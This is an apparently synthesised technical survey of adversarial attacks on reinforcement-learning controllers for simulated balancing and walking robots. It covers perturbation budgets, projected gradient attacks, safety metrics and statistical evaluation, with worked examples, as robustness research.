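# Adversarial perturbations that drive simulated walking and balancing agents into unsafe states

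## The agents, the simulated tasks and the ways to disturb them

An adversarial perturbation is a small disturbance chosen by an attacker, or by a researcher acting as one, to make a trained system fail. For a simulated robot that balances or walks, it may be a few hundredths of a radian added to a joint-angle reading, a slight change to a motor command, or a push on the torso. The robot's controller is usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. Small changes to such a network's input can produce large changes in its output. A few wrong commands may be enough to make a robot that must keep its balance fall, run too fast or leave its permitted area. These are examples of unsafe states, which are physical states that an evaluator has declared unacceptable.

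The question in this research is how reliably a disturbance of limited size can bring a body into an unsafe state. Much of the research instead measures how much the disturbance reduces the agent's reward, which is a large part of why the evidence is hard to interpret.

### Cart-pole as the running case

Cart-pole is the simplest of the tasks. The controller pushes a cart left or right along a track to balance a pole hinged to the top of the cart. The Farama Foundation maintains Gymnasium, a widely used library of reinforcement-learning tasks, and documents a current version of cart-pole, InvertedPendulum-v5, on its *Inverted Pendulum* page.

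The state is the full physical situation, described here by four numbers, the cart's position, the pole's angle and the velocity of each. The observation is what the controller receives, in this task the same four numbers. The action is one force between −3 and 3 newtons. The policy is the trained function that maps an observation to an action. The simulator gives a reward at every time step, here 1 as long as the pole leans less than 0.2 radians (about 11.5 degrees) from the vertical. An episode is one run of the task. It starts from a near-upright position with random offsets of up to 0.01 and ends when the pole passes 0.2 radians or after 1000 steps. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, so the maximum is 1000. Most training algorithms optimise a discounted sum, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$ with $\gamma$ just below 1, which gives later rewards slightly less weight.

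The state and the observation contain the same numbers here, but the simulator stores them separately, so an attacker can change one without changing the other.

The name "cart-pole" covers several tasks. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page lists CartPole-v1 under classic control, not under the MuJoCo tasks. The agent has only two actions, a fixed push left or right. An episode ends after 500 steps, or when the pole passes 12 degrees, or when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. A cart that drifts to the end of its track with the pole upright therefore fails in CartPole-v1 but keeps earning full reward in InvertedPendulum-v5, whose documented rules set no limit on cart position.

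### MuJoCo and its two families of tasks

MuJoCo ("Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact") is a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move, collide and rest on the ground. DeepMind acquired it in October 2021 and released it as open source in 2022, according to the Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* page. Several of the safety studies use Bullet, another physics engine, instead.

MuJoCo approximates physics by advancing in short, fixed time steps. Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018) warn in *DeepMind Control Suite* that errors from these steps can make the simulated physics diverge, and that learning agents are good at finding and exploiting such instabilities. An attack might find them too. Several Gymnasium tasks end the episode when any state value stops being finite, so an early end doesn't always mean the agent fell.

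Two families of tasks run on MuJoCo. The first comes from Gym, which OpenAI published in 2016, and its successor, Gymnasium. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes it as a maintained interface with a wide range of built-in environments. Eleven of these use MuJoCo. The second family is DeepMind's Control Suite, which appeared in 2018. In *dm_control*, Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2020) restated the suite's conventions and added bodies. The suite is still used. For example, *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) reports results on 20 tasks from a reimplementation of the suite for graphics processors.

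The table gives the four most important bodies, in both families. The symbol $\|a\|^2$ stands for the sum of the squared action values, which is used as a penalty for effort.

| Task | Numbers observed | Numbers in the action | Reward per step | What ends an episode early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum-v5 | 4 | 1 | 1 while upright | Pole angle beyond 0.2 rad |
| Walker2d-v5 | 17 | 6 | 1 + forward speed − 0.001‖a‖² | Torso height outside 0.8–2.0 m, or torso angle beyond 1 rad |
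| Humanoid-v5 | 348 | 17 | 5 + 1.25 × forward speed − 0.1‖a‖² − contact cost | Torso height outside 1.0–2.0 m |
| Ant-v5 | 105 | 8 | 1 + forward speed − 0.5‖a‖² − contact cost | Torso height outside 0.2–1.0 m |
| Control Suite Cart-pole | 5 | 1 | 0 to 1, for a balanced pole | Nothing |
| Control Suite Walker | 24 | 6 | 0 to 1, for an upright, high torso and, in two of three tasks, forward speed | Nothing |
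| Control Suite Humanoid | 67 | 21 | 0 to 1, for standing or for moving at 1 or 10 m/s | Nothing |
| Control Suite Quadruped | 58 | 12 | 0 to 1, for walking or running | Nothing |

The walker is a flat figure with seven parts (a torso, two thighs, two lower legs and two feet). It moves only in a vertical plane, so it can fall forwards or backwards but not sideways. The humanoid moves in three dimensions and has arms. The ant is a four-legged robot 75 cm tall, with two moving parts in each leg. The Control Suite had no equivalent of the ant in 2018 but later added the Quadruped, which has three motors per leg.

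The number of values an agent observes varies between tasks for reasons that have little to do with its body. According to the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page, only 45 of the 348 values in Humanoid-v5 are ordinary positions and velocities; the rest describe the mass, inertia and velocity of each body part, and the forces from motors and contacts. The Farama Foundation's *Ant* page lists 78 of Ant-v5's 105 values as contact forces. An attacker allowed to alter every observed value can therefore change 348 on Gymnasium's humanoid and 67 on DeepMind's.

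The families differ most in what happens after a fall. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) already gave a negative reward for falls and ended the episode early, using simple thresholds on height and, for the walker, torso angle. Gymnasium keeps these thresholds, so an agent that falls loses all later reward. The Control Suite has no terminal states in any of these tasks. Its evaluations always run for 1000 steps, with returns between 0 and 1000, and a walker that falls earns less until it gets up, if it does.

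Gymnasium's thresholds do not define safety either. The ant's rule tests the height of the torso but not its orientation, so an ant lying on its back may carry on if its torso stays above 20 cm. Episodes with the half-cheetah, a two-dimensional, two-legged runner in the same family, never terminate, according to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page. Users can also change the thresholds. An example in the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* replaces the standard body with a small commercial humanoid robot and lowers the permitted height range to between 0.275 and 0.5 m.

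Version numbers matter when comparing papers. An earlier edition of the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page lists 376 observations for the humanoid, and older Gym documentation lists 111 for the ant. Version 4 of the ant leaves out contact forces by default, which reduces its observations to 27. The foundation's *Walker2D* page records that in versions 2 to 4 the walker's left foot had a friction of 1.9 and its right foot 0.9, so attacks on those versions targeted a body with less grip on one side. Version 5 gives both feet 1.9. The foundation treats versions 2 and 3 as equivalent but advises against comparing ant and humanoid results from either with those from version 4. It also reports that training performance changed in version 5 for most tasks.

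### Where a disturbance can enter

Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*, wrote the simulated system as two equations and marked the terms that an adversary could change. With the action and the starting state added, the scheme covers the whole loop:

$$o_t = g(s_t) + \omega_t, \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t) + \alpha_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t; \mu) + \nu_t .$$

Here $g$ turns the state into an observation, $\pi$ is the policy, $f$ is the physics and $\mu$ holds the physical parameters, such as mass and friction.

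An observation attack works through $\omega_t$. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard formal version, in which the policy acts on a false observation while the simulator continues from the true state. If the pole leans 0.02 radians to the right and the false observation shows it leaning 0.02 radians to the left, the policy pushes the wrong way and the real lean grows, even though the attack applies no force to the pole.

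An action attack changes the policy's command by $\alpha_t$ before it reaches the motors. The motors' limits still apply, so if a pendulum policy is already pushing with the maximum 3 newtons, the attacker cannot make it push harder in that direction.

The term $\nu_t$ perturbs the physical state. Mandlekar and colleagues added the perturbation directly to the state, whereas an external force, such as a shove on the torso, acts through the physics and changes velocities first. An attacker can also change $\mu$, for example by making a leg heavier or the floor more slippery. Mandlekar and colleagues let such parameters range from half to one and a half times their normal value.

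The last thing an attacker can perturb is the starting state $s_0$. Gymnasium already randomises it, shifting each number by up to 0.005 for the walker and 0.01 for the humanoid. An attacker would choose the shift instead of drawing it at random. Random starts produce some failures even without an attacker, so a count of failures under attack means little without the same count for the undisturbed agent. Zhang and colleagues ran unperturbed agents for 100 episodes on each of four MuJoCo tasks and found occasional runs with rewards far below the median.

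Timing is a separate choice. Some attackers act at every step; Mandlekar and colleagues perturbed each step with a fixed probability.

How much the attacker knows also matters. A white-box attacker has the policy's parameters and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker has neither, and must work from the agent's visible behaviour or build the attack on a substitute network and hope that it transfers. Some attackers fall in between because they can query the policy for its response to any input, or have the critic, a second network from training that estimates future reward. Attackers also differ in what they know about the physics, which the term "white-box" in a paper's abstract usually doesn't cover. An attacker who wants a fall twenty steps from now has to predict where the body will go, using either the simulator or a learned dynamics model, a network trained to predict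 the next state from the current state and action.

### The perturbation budget

Without a limit, an attacker could replace the observation with anything and the experiment would show nothing. Zhang and colleagues therefore confine the false observation to a permitted set around the true one. The usual choice is a norm ball,

$$B_p(o, \varepsilon) = \{\hat o : \|\hat o - o\|_p \le \varepsilon\},$$

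where $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. With the maximum norm ($p = \infty$) the ball is a box, and the attacker may change each number by up to $\varepsilon$. With the Euclidean norm ($p = 2$) it is a sphere, and the changes share one total. The difference grows with the number of observations. A corner of the box lies at Euclidean distance $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ from the centre: twice $\varepsilon$ for the pendulum's 4 numbers, nearly nineteen times $\varepsilon$ for Humanoid-v5's 348.

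Differences in units cause more trouble than the choice of norm. Every pixel in an image has the same scale, but the pendulum's observation mixes metres, radians, metres per second and radians per second. Without rescaling, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ lets the attacker misreport the pole's angle by 0.1 radians, half the angle that counts as failure, while the same change to a fast runner's joint velocity would have little effect. Mandlekar and colleagues gave this as their reason for avoiding a fixed step of equal size in every dimension.

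Many experimenters instead normalise observations before the policy receives them, typically by subtracting each number's mean $m_i$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$. A budget of $\varepsilon$ on the normalised number then permits a physical change of $\varepsilon\sigma_i$. If a good pendulum agent holds the angle to a standard deviation of 0.01 radians, the same $\varepsilon = 0.1$ permits an error of 0.001 radians, a hundredth of what it permitted on raw values. Because $\sigma_i$ comes from the agent's own experience, a steadier agent faces a physically smaller attack at the same nominal budget, which can make it look more robust than it is when agents are compared.

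In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) scaled states to between 0 and 1 and bounded the attack in Euclidean norm, so their $\varepsilon$ is a fraction of a range. Gymnasium lists the range of its MuJoCo observations as minus to plus infinity, so someone has to choose a finite range before scaling them this way. A value such as $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is almost impossible to interpret without the norm and the scaling.

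A perturbed observation inside the ball may also describe a physically impossible state. Mandlekar and colleagues restricted their observations to joint angles and velocities so that a perturbed vector would still describe a physically realisable state. In Humanoid-v5, the torso's orientation is a quaternion, four numbers whose squares must sum to 1, and changing them independently breaks that rule. A simple plausibility check on the sensor readings could catch such an attack.

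### The projected gradient method

The attacker still has to find a harmful point inside the ball. In the white-box case, attackers usually use the projected gradient method, which works as follows for an observation attack.

1. Choose a loss $L(\hat o)$ that rises as the false observation serves the attacker better. It might measure how far the resulting action departs from the original one, or how close the predicted next state comes to a fall.
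2. Start at the true observation, or at a random point in the ball.
3. Compute the gradient of $L$ with respect to the observation, by backpropagation through the policy. The policy's parameters stay fixed.
4. Take a small step of size $\eta$ in the direction that raises $L$.
5. If the step has left the ball, return to the nearest permitted point. For the box this means clipping each number to within $\varepsilon$ of its true value; for the sphere it means shrinking the whole change to length $\varepsilon$.
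6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a set number of times, then give the result to the policy. The simulator applies the policy's action to the true state, and at the next time step the computation begins again.

For the maximum norm, steps 3 to 5 amount to

$$\hat o^{\,k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[o-\varepsilon,\; o+\varepsilon]}\left(\hat o^{\,k} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla L(\hat o^{\,k})\right).$$

A single step with $\eta = \varepsilon$ from the true observation is the fast gradient sign method, the older and weaker form of the attack. A linear policy shows why it uses the sign. Suppose the force on the cart is $x + 20\theta + 2\dot x + 4\dot\theta$, where $x$ is the cart's position and $\theta$ the pole's angle. If the attacker can change each number by at most 0.01, the force changes most when every number moves by the full 0.01 in the direction of its coefficient's sign. The change is then $0.01 \times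 (1 + 20 + 2 + 4) = 0.27$ newtons, nearly a tenth of the motor's maximum. Random errors of the same size would partly cancel. A neural network is only locally linear, so the stronger form of the attack takes repeated small steps.

If $L$ measures the difference between the new action and the old one, the method cannot move away from the true observation, because the difference is at its minimum there and the gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues, who needed the same search for training, added random noise to each step to escape that point. They also note that the search gives only a lower bound on the worst case. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe, since a stronger perturbation may exist that the search missed.

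An attack can work without gradients. Pattanaik and colleagues also tried random search, which draws several noise samples at each step, computes the policy's action for each, and keeps the sample whose action has the lowest value according to the critic. This also degraded performance, though less than their gradient-based version.

### From images to walking bodies

The methods came from computer vision. Mandlekar and colleagues credit Szegedy and colleagues with discovering that changes too small to see could make an image classifier give the wrong label, and Goodfellow and colleagues with the fast gradient sign method. Huang and colleagues then applied that method to agents playing Atari games from screen images, replacing the probability of a label with the probability of an action. Behzadan and Munir attacked game-playing agents without access to their networks, using perturbations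 transferred from another network. Lin and colleagues tried to lure such agents into a chosen state, and attacks that aim for a particular fall developed directly from this approach.

One explanation for the weakness of image classifiers was that they take in so many pixels that thousands of tiny changes can add up. An inverted pendulum's state has only four numbers, so it was unclear whether the same attacks would work on robots. In 2017, Mandlekar and colleagues attacked policies for the inverted pendulum, half-cheetah, hopper and walker in MuJoCo, and Pattanaik and colleagues attacked agents on cart-pole, mountain car, hopper and half-cheetah. Both groups found that the attacks reduced performance, so adversarial attacks do not require high-dimensional input.

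Researchers disagreed about what the attacker should aim for. Pattanaik and colleagues criticised another group's loss, the squared size of the action, as a heuristic not guaranteed to do the most damage. Their own attacker seeks the action with the lowest estimated future reward. Zhang and colleagues' optimal adversary also minimises expected total reward, and neither objective explicitly includes a fall.

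## How unsafe outcomes are defined and counted

An evaluator must define the set $U$ of unsafe physical states before counting unsafe outcomes. For constrained agents, which learn to maximise return while keeping their expected safety cost below a limit, $U$ follows from a cost function $c$ that gives every time step a cost of zero or more. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, define a state as unsafe if entering it incurs a cost above zero. A fall therefore counts only if the cost function gives it a positive cost.

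Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, work with cars and drones in Bullet, with the driving simulator MetaDrive, and with a small wheeled robot, rather than with MuJoCo's walkers. Their thresholds show how much the definition of unsafe depends on the evaluator's choices. In two of the Bullet tasks, a step has a safety cost of 1 if the vehicle strays more than 2 units from the middle of a corridor or moves faster than 1.5 units, even if it does both. In MetaDrive, a step has a safety cost of 1 if the car exceeds 10 km/h. Collisions and leaving the road end the episode but add no safety cost, so a car that crashes without exceeding 10 km/h has a safety cost of zero. Fan and colleagues log those endings separately. For the robot, they set the limit on turning rate at the undisturbed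 agent's own 95th percentile, so the undisturbed agent exceeds it in about 5% of steps by construction.

Gymnasium's walking tasks have no cost function. The easiest substitute is the rule that ends an episode, but other rules are possible. A walker crouching with its torso at 0.9 m is safe under that rule, which sets a lower limit of 0.8 m, but unsafe under a stricter limit of 1.0 m.

### The measures

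Suppose the evaluator runs $N$ episodes with a limit of $H$ steps each. Episode $i$ lasts $T_i$ steps, and $C_i$ is the sum of $c$ over those steps. If $c$ is 1 on every violating step and 0 on all others, $C_i$ is the number of violating steps.

| Measure | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to a target failure state | $d(s_{t+1}, s_{\text{fail}})$ | How far the body is from one chosen bad state |
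| Fall-free rate | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[s_t^i \notin U \text{ for all } t]$, with $U$ the fallen states | Share of episodes in which the agent never falls |
| Episode cost | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i C_i$ | Average number of violating steps in an episode |
| Violation rate | $\sum_i C_i \,/\, \sum_i T_i$ | Share of the steps actually run that violate a rule |
| Termination rate | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[T_i < H]$ | Share of episodes that the simulator ends early |
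| Time to first failure | $\tau_i = \min\{t : s_t^i \in U\}$ | Steps until the body first enters an unsafe state |
| Smallest failing budget | $\varepsilon^* = \min\{\varepsilon : \text{some perturbation within } \varepsilon \text{ leads into } U\}$ | The weakest attack that can succeed |

**Distance to a target failure state** was first used as a loss function for attacks. Weng, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control*, attacked MuJoCo agents using a learned dynamics model and judged the attacks by both the unsafe states they caused and the drop in performance. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively*, extended the approach to teams of agents, including a MuJoCo ant whose legs are controlled by several agents. Their attack searches for the false observation that brings the predicted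 next state closest to the target failure state, $s_{\text{fail}}$.

Distance to the target state is useful for guiding an attack because it gives the attacker a gradient long before the agent fails. It is a poor way to count failures, because a body can come close to the target without falling, or fall in some other way and stay far from it. The choice of units also distorts the distance. If a walker's torso is 0.85 m higher than in the target state and one of its joints turns 5 radians per second faster, the joint contributes about 35 times as much as the height to the squared Euclidean distance.

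Pham and colleagues also have to choose the target state. Either an expert specifies it, or they use the state that followed the lowest-reward transition in recorded data. The second method requires no knowledge of the body, but the lowest reward may not come from a fall. In Gymnasium's walker task, for example, a walker lurching backwards at 3 m/s earns about −2 for that step while still upright.

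**The fall-free rate** does not account for when a fall happens, so it depends heavily on episode length. If an agent under attack has a constant 0.2% chance of falling at each step, it survives about 55% of 300-step episodes (the length Fan and colleagues use in Bullet) but about 14% of 1000-step episodes (Gymnasium's default for the walker).

**Episode cost** is a discounted sum in Liu and colleagues' theory, as in most training, but a plain sum in Fan and colleagues' evaluations. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 300 counts about 5% as much as one at the start. An agent that tends to break the rules late can therefore meet its training limit and still have a high plain cost. The limit may also be above zero, so some violations can occur without any attack. For this reason, Liu and colleagues define an attack's effectiveness as the increase in expected cost over that of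 the undisturbed agent.

**The termination rate** depends on the simulator's ending rule, which may differ from $U$. It is always zero for Gymnasium's half-cheetah and for the Control Suite tasks described earlier, however often the bodies fall. If the ending rule and $U$ are the same, only the last step of an episode can be a violation. The termination rate and the average episode cost then both equal the share of episodes with a fall, and the violation rate equals the number of falls per step. The violation rate can therefore be low even when every episode ends in a fall. For example, a walker that always falls at step 50 has a violation rate of only 2%.

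**Time to first failure** distinguishes an immediate fall from a late one, but it is undefined for episodes in which the agent never fails. Leaving those episodes out can reverse a comparison between attacks. Suppose one attack topples the agent in 5 of 50 episodes, always at step 20, and another topples it in all 50, always at step 100. An average over only the failed episodes makes the first attack look five times faster, even though it rarely topples the agent. Taking the median over all episodes, with those without a failure ranked last, avoids this problem as long as more than half of the episodes fail. Otherwise, the evaluator can only report that the median exceeds the episode limit.

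**The smallest failing budget**, $\varepsilon^*$, is the smallest limit on the disturbance at which a policy can be driven into an unsafe state. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) describes a simple way to estimate it. The experimenters perturbed the starting states at random and ran 1000 simulations for every policy on a task. If any policy produced no unsafe state, they raised $\varepsilon$ by 0.0005 and tried again, until every policy had failed at least once. The final $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on $\varepsilon^*$ for every policy in the group, including the most resistant. Random sampling can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs on average once in 1000 runs has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1000 runs, so an attacker who searches deliberately may succeed with a smaller budget.

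If an evaluator enlarges the unsafe set $U$ and rescores the same recorded episodes, the fall-free rate and the smallest failing budget can only go down, episode cost and violation rate can only go up, and the first failure can only come earlier. Two papers that use the same measure on the same body may therefore report different values only because one set a stricter height limit. The termination rate and the distance to a fixed target do not change.

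### Two attacks ranked in opposite orders

The choice of measure can change which attack looks worse. In an invented example, Attack 1 causes 100 violating steps in a full 1000-step episode, while Attack 2 causes 25 in an episode that ends when the agent falls at step 50. Attack 1 causes more violating steps, but Attack 2 has the higher violation rate, at 50% of steps compared with 10%.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
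|---|---|---|
| Steps run | 1000 | 50 |
| Episode cost | 100 | 25 |
| Violation rate | 10% | 50% |
| Episode ended by a fall | No | Yes |
| Violating steps plus steps never run, divided by 1000 | 10% | 97.5% |

Attack 1 is four times worse by episode cost, but attack 2 is five times worse by violation rate. Episode cost is the violation rate multiplied by the number of steps run, and attack 2 ended the episode before many violations could accumulate. A stronger attack can therefore appear weaker when measured by episode cost. Fan and colleagues observed this with a drone in Bullet, whose episode cost fell at the largest budgets while its violation rate kept rising. They recommend reporting both figures together with the termination rate.

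The last row of the table follows the scoring rule they adopted for their wheeled robot, which counts every step remaining after the robot leaves the track as a violation. This prevents an early failure from getting a low violation count, but it also makes a fall at step 50 as bad as 950 further violations. Whether that is right depends on the robot. If a fall breaks it, attack 2 is worse regardless of the step counts. If it can get up unharmed and the violations are moments of excessive speed near people, attack 1 may be worse.

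The violation rate also depends on how the episodes are combined. Pooling the steps from the two episodes gives 125 violations in 1050 steps, or 11.9%, while averaging the episodes' separate rates gives 30%. Fan and colleagues use the pooled rate, which gives long episodes more weight, so a few quick falls hardly change it.

### Why return misleads in both directions

In Gymnasium's MuJoCo running tasks, the reward consists of a survival bonus, a payment for forward speed and some penalties. Summed over an episode, this gives

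$$R = b\,T + \frac{w}{\Delta t}\,D - \text{penalties},$$

where $b$ is the survival bonus per step, $T$ the number of steps before the episode ends, $w$ the weight on speed, $\Delta t$ the time between actions and $D$ the distance travelled forwards. The return mixes how long the agent lasted with how far it went, in proportions that vary from task to task. The constants below follow from the Farama Foundation's documentation of the current versions.

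| Task | Bonus per step | Reward per metre forward | A fall ends the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum-v5 | 1 | None | Yes |
| Humanoid-v5 | 5 | 83 | Yes |
| Walker2d-v5 | 1 | 125 | Yes |
| Ant-v5 | 1 | 20 | Only if the torso's height leaves its range |
| HalfCheetah-v5 | 0 | 20 | No |

On the inverted pendulum, return and survival time are the same, so a return of 92 means that the pole fell after about 92 steps. For the humanoid, the two are still fairly closely related. Walking at 1 m/s, it earns 6.25 per step before penalties, of which 5 is the survival bonus. If the penalties are small and it never moves backwards, a humanoid that stays up for 1000 steps earns about 5000 or more, so a return of 1000 is good evidence of a fall. A return of 5000 could come from a humanoid that stood still throughout or from one that ran at 4 m/s and fell at step 500.

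The walker's return can depend more on speed than on survival. At 4 m/s it earns 5 per step, or 5000 over a full episode, ignoring penalties. An attack that slows it to 1 m/s without a fall reduces the return to 2000, while one that makes it fall at step 600 without slowing it first reduces the return to 3000. Measured by lost return, the attack that causes no fall is therefore stronger. The half-cheetah has no survival bonus, as the Farama Foundation documents, so its return mostly measures distance. It continues to earn reward if it lands on its back and keeps sliding forwards.

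An experimenter can switch off the rule that ends an episode when the walker falls. In version 5, a fallen walker then loses its survival bonus, but the episode continues and any forward movement still earns reward.

Return can also rise as safety gets worse. Suppose the evaluator counts any walker speed above 3 m/s as unsafe. An attack that raises the speed from 2.5 to 4 m/s for a whole episode increases the return from 3500 to 5000 and the episode cost from 0 to 1000. Liu and colleagues call policies "tempting" if they earn a higher return than the best policy that respects the safety limit. All tempting policies must break the limit, because no policy that respects it can earn more than the best one that does. An attack that pushes an agent's expected return above that of the best safe policy has therefore made the agent unsafe. In practice, though, nobody knows exactly what the best safe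 policy's return is, and a mediocre agent's return could rise somewhat without the agent breaking the limit.

Liu and colleagues evaluate an attack by the increase in expected cost and the change in expected return. They call it stealthy if the return doesn't fall, reasoning that a large loss of reward might let the agent detect the attack. Fan and colleagues found some agents in Bullet whose return rose along with their violations. Under the smaller attacks, others drove more slowly, had lower returns and committed no violations.

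### How many episodes, and how many agents

An attack that causes no falls in 50 episodes may still be dangerous. If the true chance of a fall is $p$ and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing none in 50 is $(1-p)^{50}$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058.$$

If an agent completes 50 episodes without a fall, the 95% upper confidence bound on its fall rate is still about one episode in seventeen. Bringing the bound below 1% takes 299 episodes without a fall, and bringing it below 0.1% takes 2995. Running that many episodes is often practical in a simulator but rarely on a physical robot.

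Rates in the middle of the scale are also imprecise. A fall-free rate of 80% measured over 50 episodes has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 11 points in each direction. With this many episodes, a ten-point difference between two attacks could easily be due to chance.

Fifty runs of a deterministic agent from the same starting state in a deterministic simulator are identical, so they count as one observation. Steps within an episode aren't independent either, because an agent that is speeding now will probably be speeding at the next step. Treating the 15,000 steps in fifty 300-step episodes as separate observations of the violation rate would therefore give a far too narrow confidence interval. The evaluator should estimate the error from differences between whole episodes.

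Many papers report a standard deviation with each mean. *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023), for example, gives the mean and standard deviation of the reward over 100 episodes. The standard deviation measures how much individual episodes vary, and it does not shrink with more episodes. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the mean, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of episodes, so here it is ten times smaller. Neither the standard deviation nor the standard error gives the share of episodes with a fall.

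Training adds another source of variation. Two agents trained with the same algorithm, on the same task, from different random seeds can end up with different gaits and different weaknesses. If $K$ agents each run $N$ episodes, the variance of the overall average is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{KN},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the spread between the agents' true averages and $\sigma_{\text{episode}}$ the spread between one agent's episodes. More episodes reduce only the second term. If fall-free rates differ between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a million episodes with one agent still leave an uncertainty of 10 points about the training method.

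Someone deploying a particular network needs to test it over many episodes, whereas a claim that a training method produces safe agents requires testing many trained agents. Fan and colleagues' main comparison uses 50 episodes per budget but only one agent per task, so its error bars apply to those agents and not to the algorithm that trained them. They tested other independently trained agents when they studied whether the attack transfers.

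### Why failed attacks do not prove safety

Even unlimited episodes would only measure the attacks that somebody ran. Let $p_k$ be the probability of a fall under attack $k$, and $p^*$ the probability under the worst perturbation that the budget permits. Every attack within the budget is one of the permitted perturbations, so

$$\max_k p_k \le p^*.$$

Like a single gradient search, a whole set of attacks therefore shows only how bad things can get at least.

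Zhang and colleagues attacked an ordinary agent on MuJoCo's inverted pendulum with several methods. Two of them, one that used the critic and one that sought the largest possible change in the agent's action, left the return at the maximum of 1000 in every episode. An evaluator who tried only these two would have reported that the pole stayed perfectly steady. A third attack, which first learns its own estimate of how each action will affect the agent's later reward, reduced the return to 92. Given this task's reward, that means the pole fell within about a tenth of the episode.

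The same attack was not always the strongest. Against an ordinary ant, it left an average return of 336, compared with 187 for the critic-based attack and 180 for the one that maximised the change in action. Zhang and colleagues therefore judge each agent by its lowest average return over five attacks. *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* goes further in one respect by training new adversaries from scratch against each finished agent, so that an agent cannot score well merely because the attacks suited a different one. A second training run might still find a stronger adversary.

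Reporting the highest fall rate among several attacks tends to overestimate the true rate when there are few episodes. Suppose five attacks each have a true fall probability of 10%, and each is tested for 50 episodes. The highest of the five observed rates will be about 15% on average, by chance. Rerunning the attack with the highest rate on new episodes, and using only the new result, removes this bias.

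Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, tried to reduce the dependence on particular attacks. At each step, their Greedy Worst-Case Reward determines which actions a perturbation could induce and follows the one with the lowest estimated value. It estimates the worst reward without running a specific attack, but it requires a finite list of actions, such as the two pushes in CartPole-v1, so it does not apply to the continuous joint torques of a walker. It also measures reward rather than whether the agent falls. Ruling out a fall requires a certificate, a proof that covers every perturbation within the budget.

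## Experiments that steer an agent toward a chosen failure

An attacker can aim to make a walker fall rather than to lower its reward. To do this, the attacker must describe the fall as a target state and predict which false reading will move the body closer to it. Weng and colleagues built such an attack by training a model of how the body moves, then using it to choose the perturbations. Most earlier attacks had no model of the physics and targeted agents that pick from a short list of actions. Theirs targeted agents with continuous motor commands on four MuJoCo bodies: a cart-pole, a fish, a walker and a humanoid.

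The paper's abstract describes the attack as much more effective and efficient than model-free ones at degrading performance and at driving agents into unsafe states. It gives no figures for either result, so it can help rank the attacks but not estimate how often a humanoid falls.

*Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns* (2021) likens the method to Lin and colleagues' "enchanting" attack on Atari agents. Both aim for a chosen state, but the search differs because an Atari agent has only a handful of possible actions, whereas each of a walker's six torques can take any value in a range. What counts as failure also depends on the body, so an attack on a fish, which can't fall over, needs a different kind of target.

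### A failure in three steps

A body described by a single number is enough to show how an aimed attack works. Let $x$ be how far the body leans, and suppose that without control the lean grows by 20% per step. The controller reads the lean and pushes back with nine-tenths of the reading. The attacker adds $\delta$ to the reading:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t, \qquad u_t = -0.9\,(x_t + \delta_t), \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_{t+1} = 0.3\,x_t - 0.9\,\delta_t .$$

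With no attack, each step removes 70% of the lean. Suppose the body starts upright, a lean of more than 0.2 to either side is unsafe, and the attacker's budget is 0.16. To tip the body to the right (positive $x$), the attacker uses $\delta = -0.16$ at every step.

| Step | True lean | Reading | Push | Next lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.160 | +0.144 | 0.144 |
| 2 | 0.144 | −0.016 | +0.014 | 0.187 |
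| 3 | 0.187 | +0.027 | −0.024 | 0.2002 |

At the first step, the controller pushes to correct a leftward lean that doesn't exist, and this push causes most of the damage. By the third step, it pushes in the right direction but far too weakly, because the reading shows only about a seventh of the true lean.

Under a constant $\delta$ the lean settles at $0.9|\delta|/0.7$, which exceeds 0.2 only if $|\delta|$ is above about 0.156. Varying $\delta$ from step to step doesn't lower this threshold, because each new lean is at most 0.3 times the previous one plus 0.9 times the budget. With a budget of 0.15 the lean never passes 0.193, however long the episode, but with 0.16 the body fails in three steps. Testing only one of these budgets would give a misleading picture of the controller.

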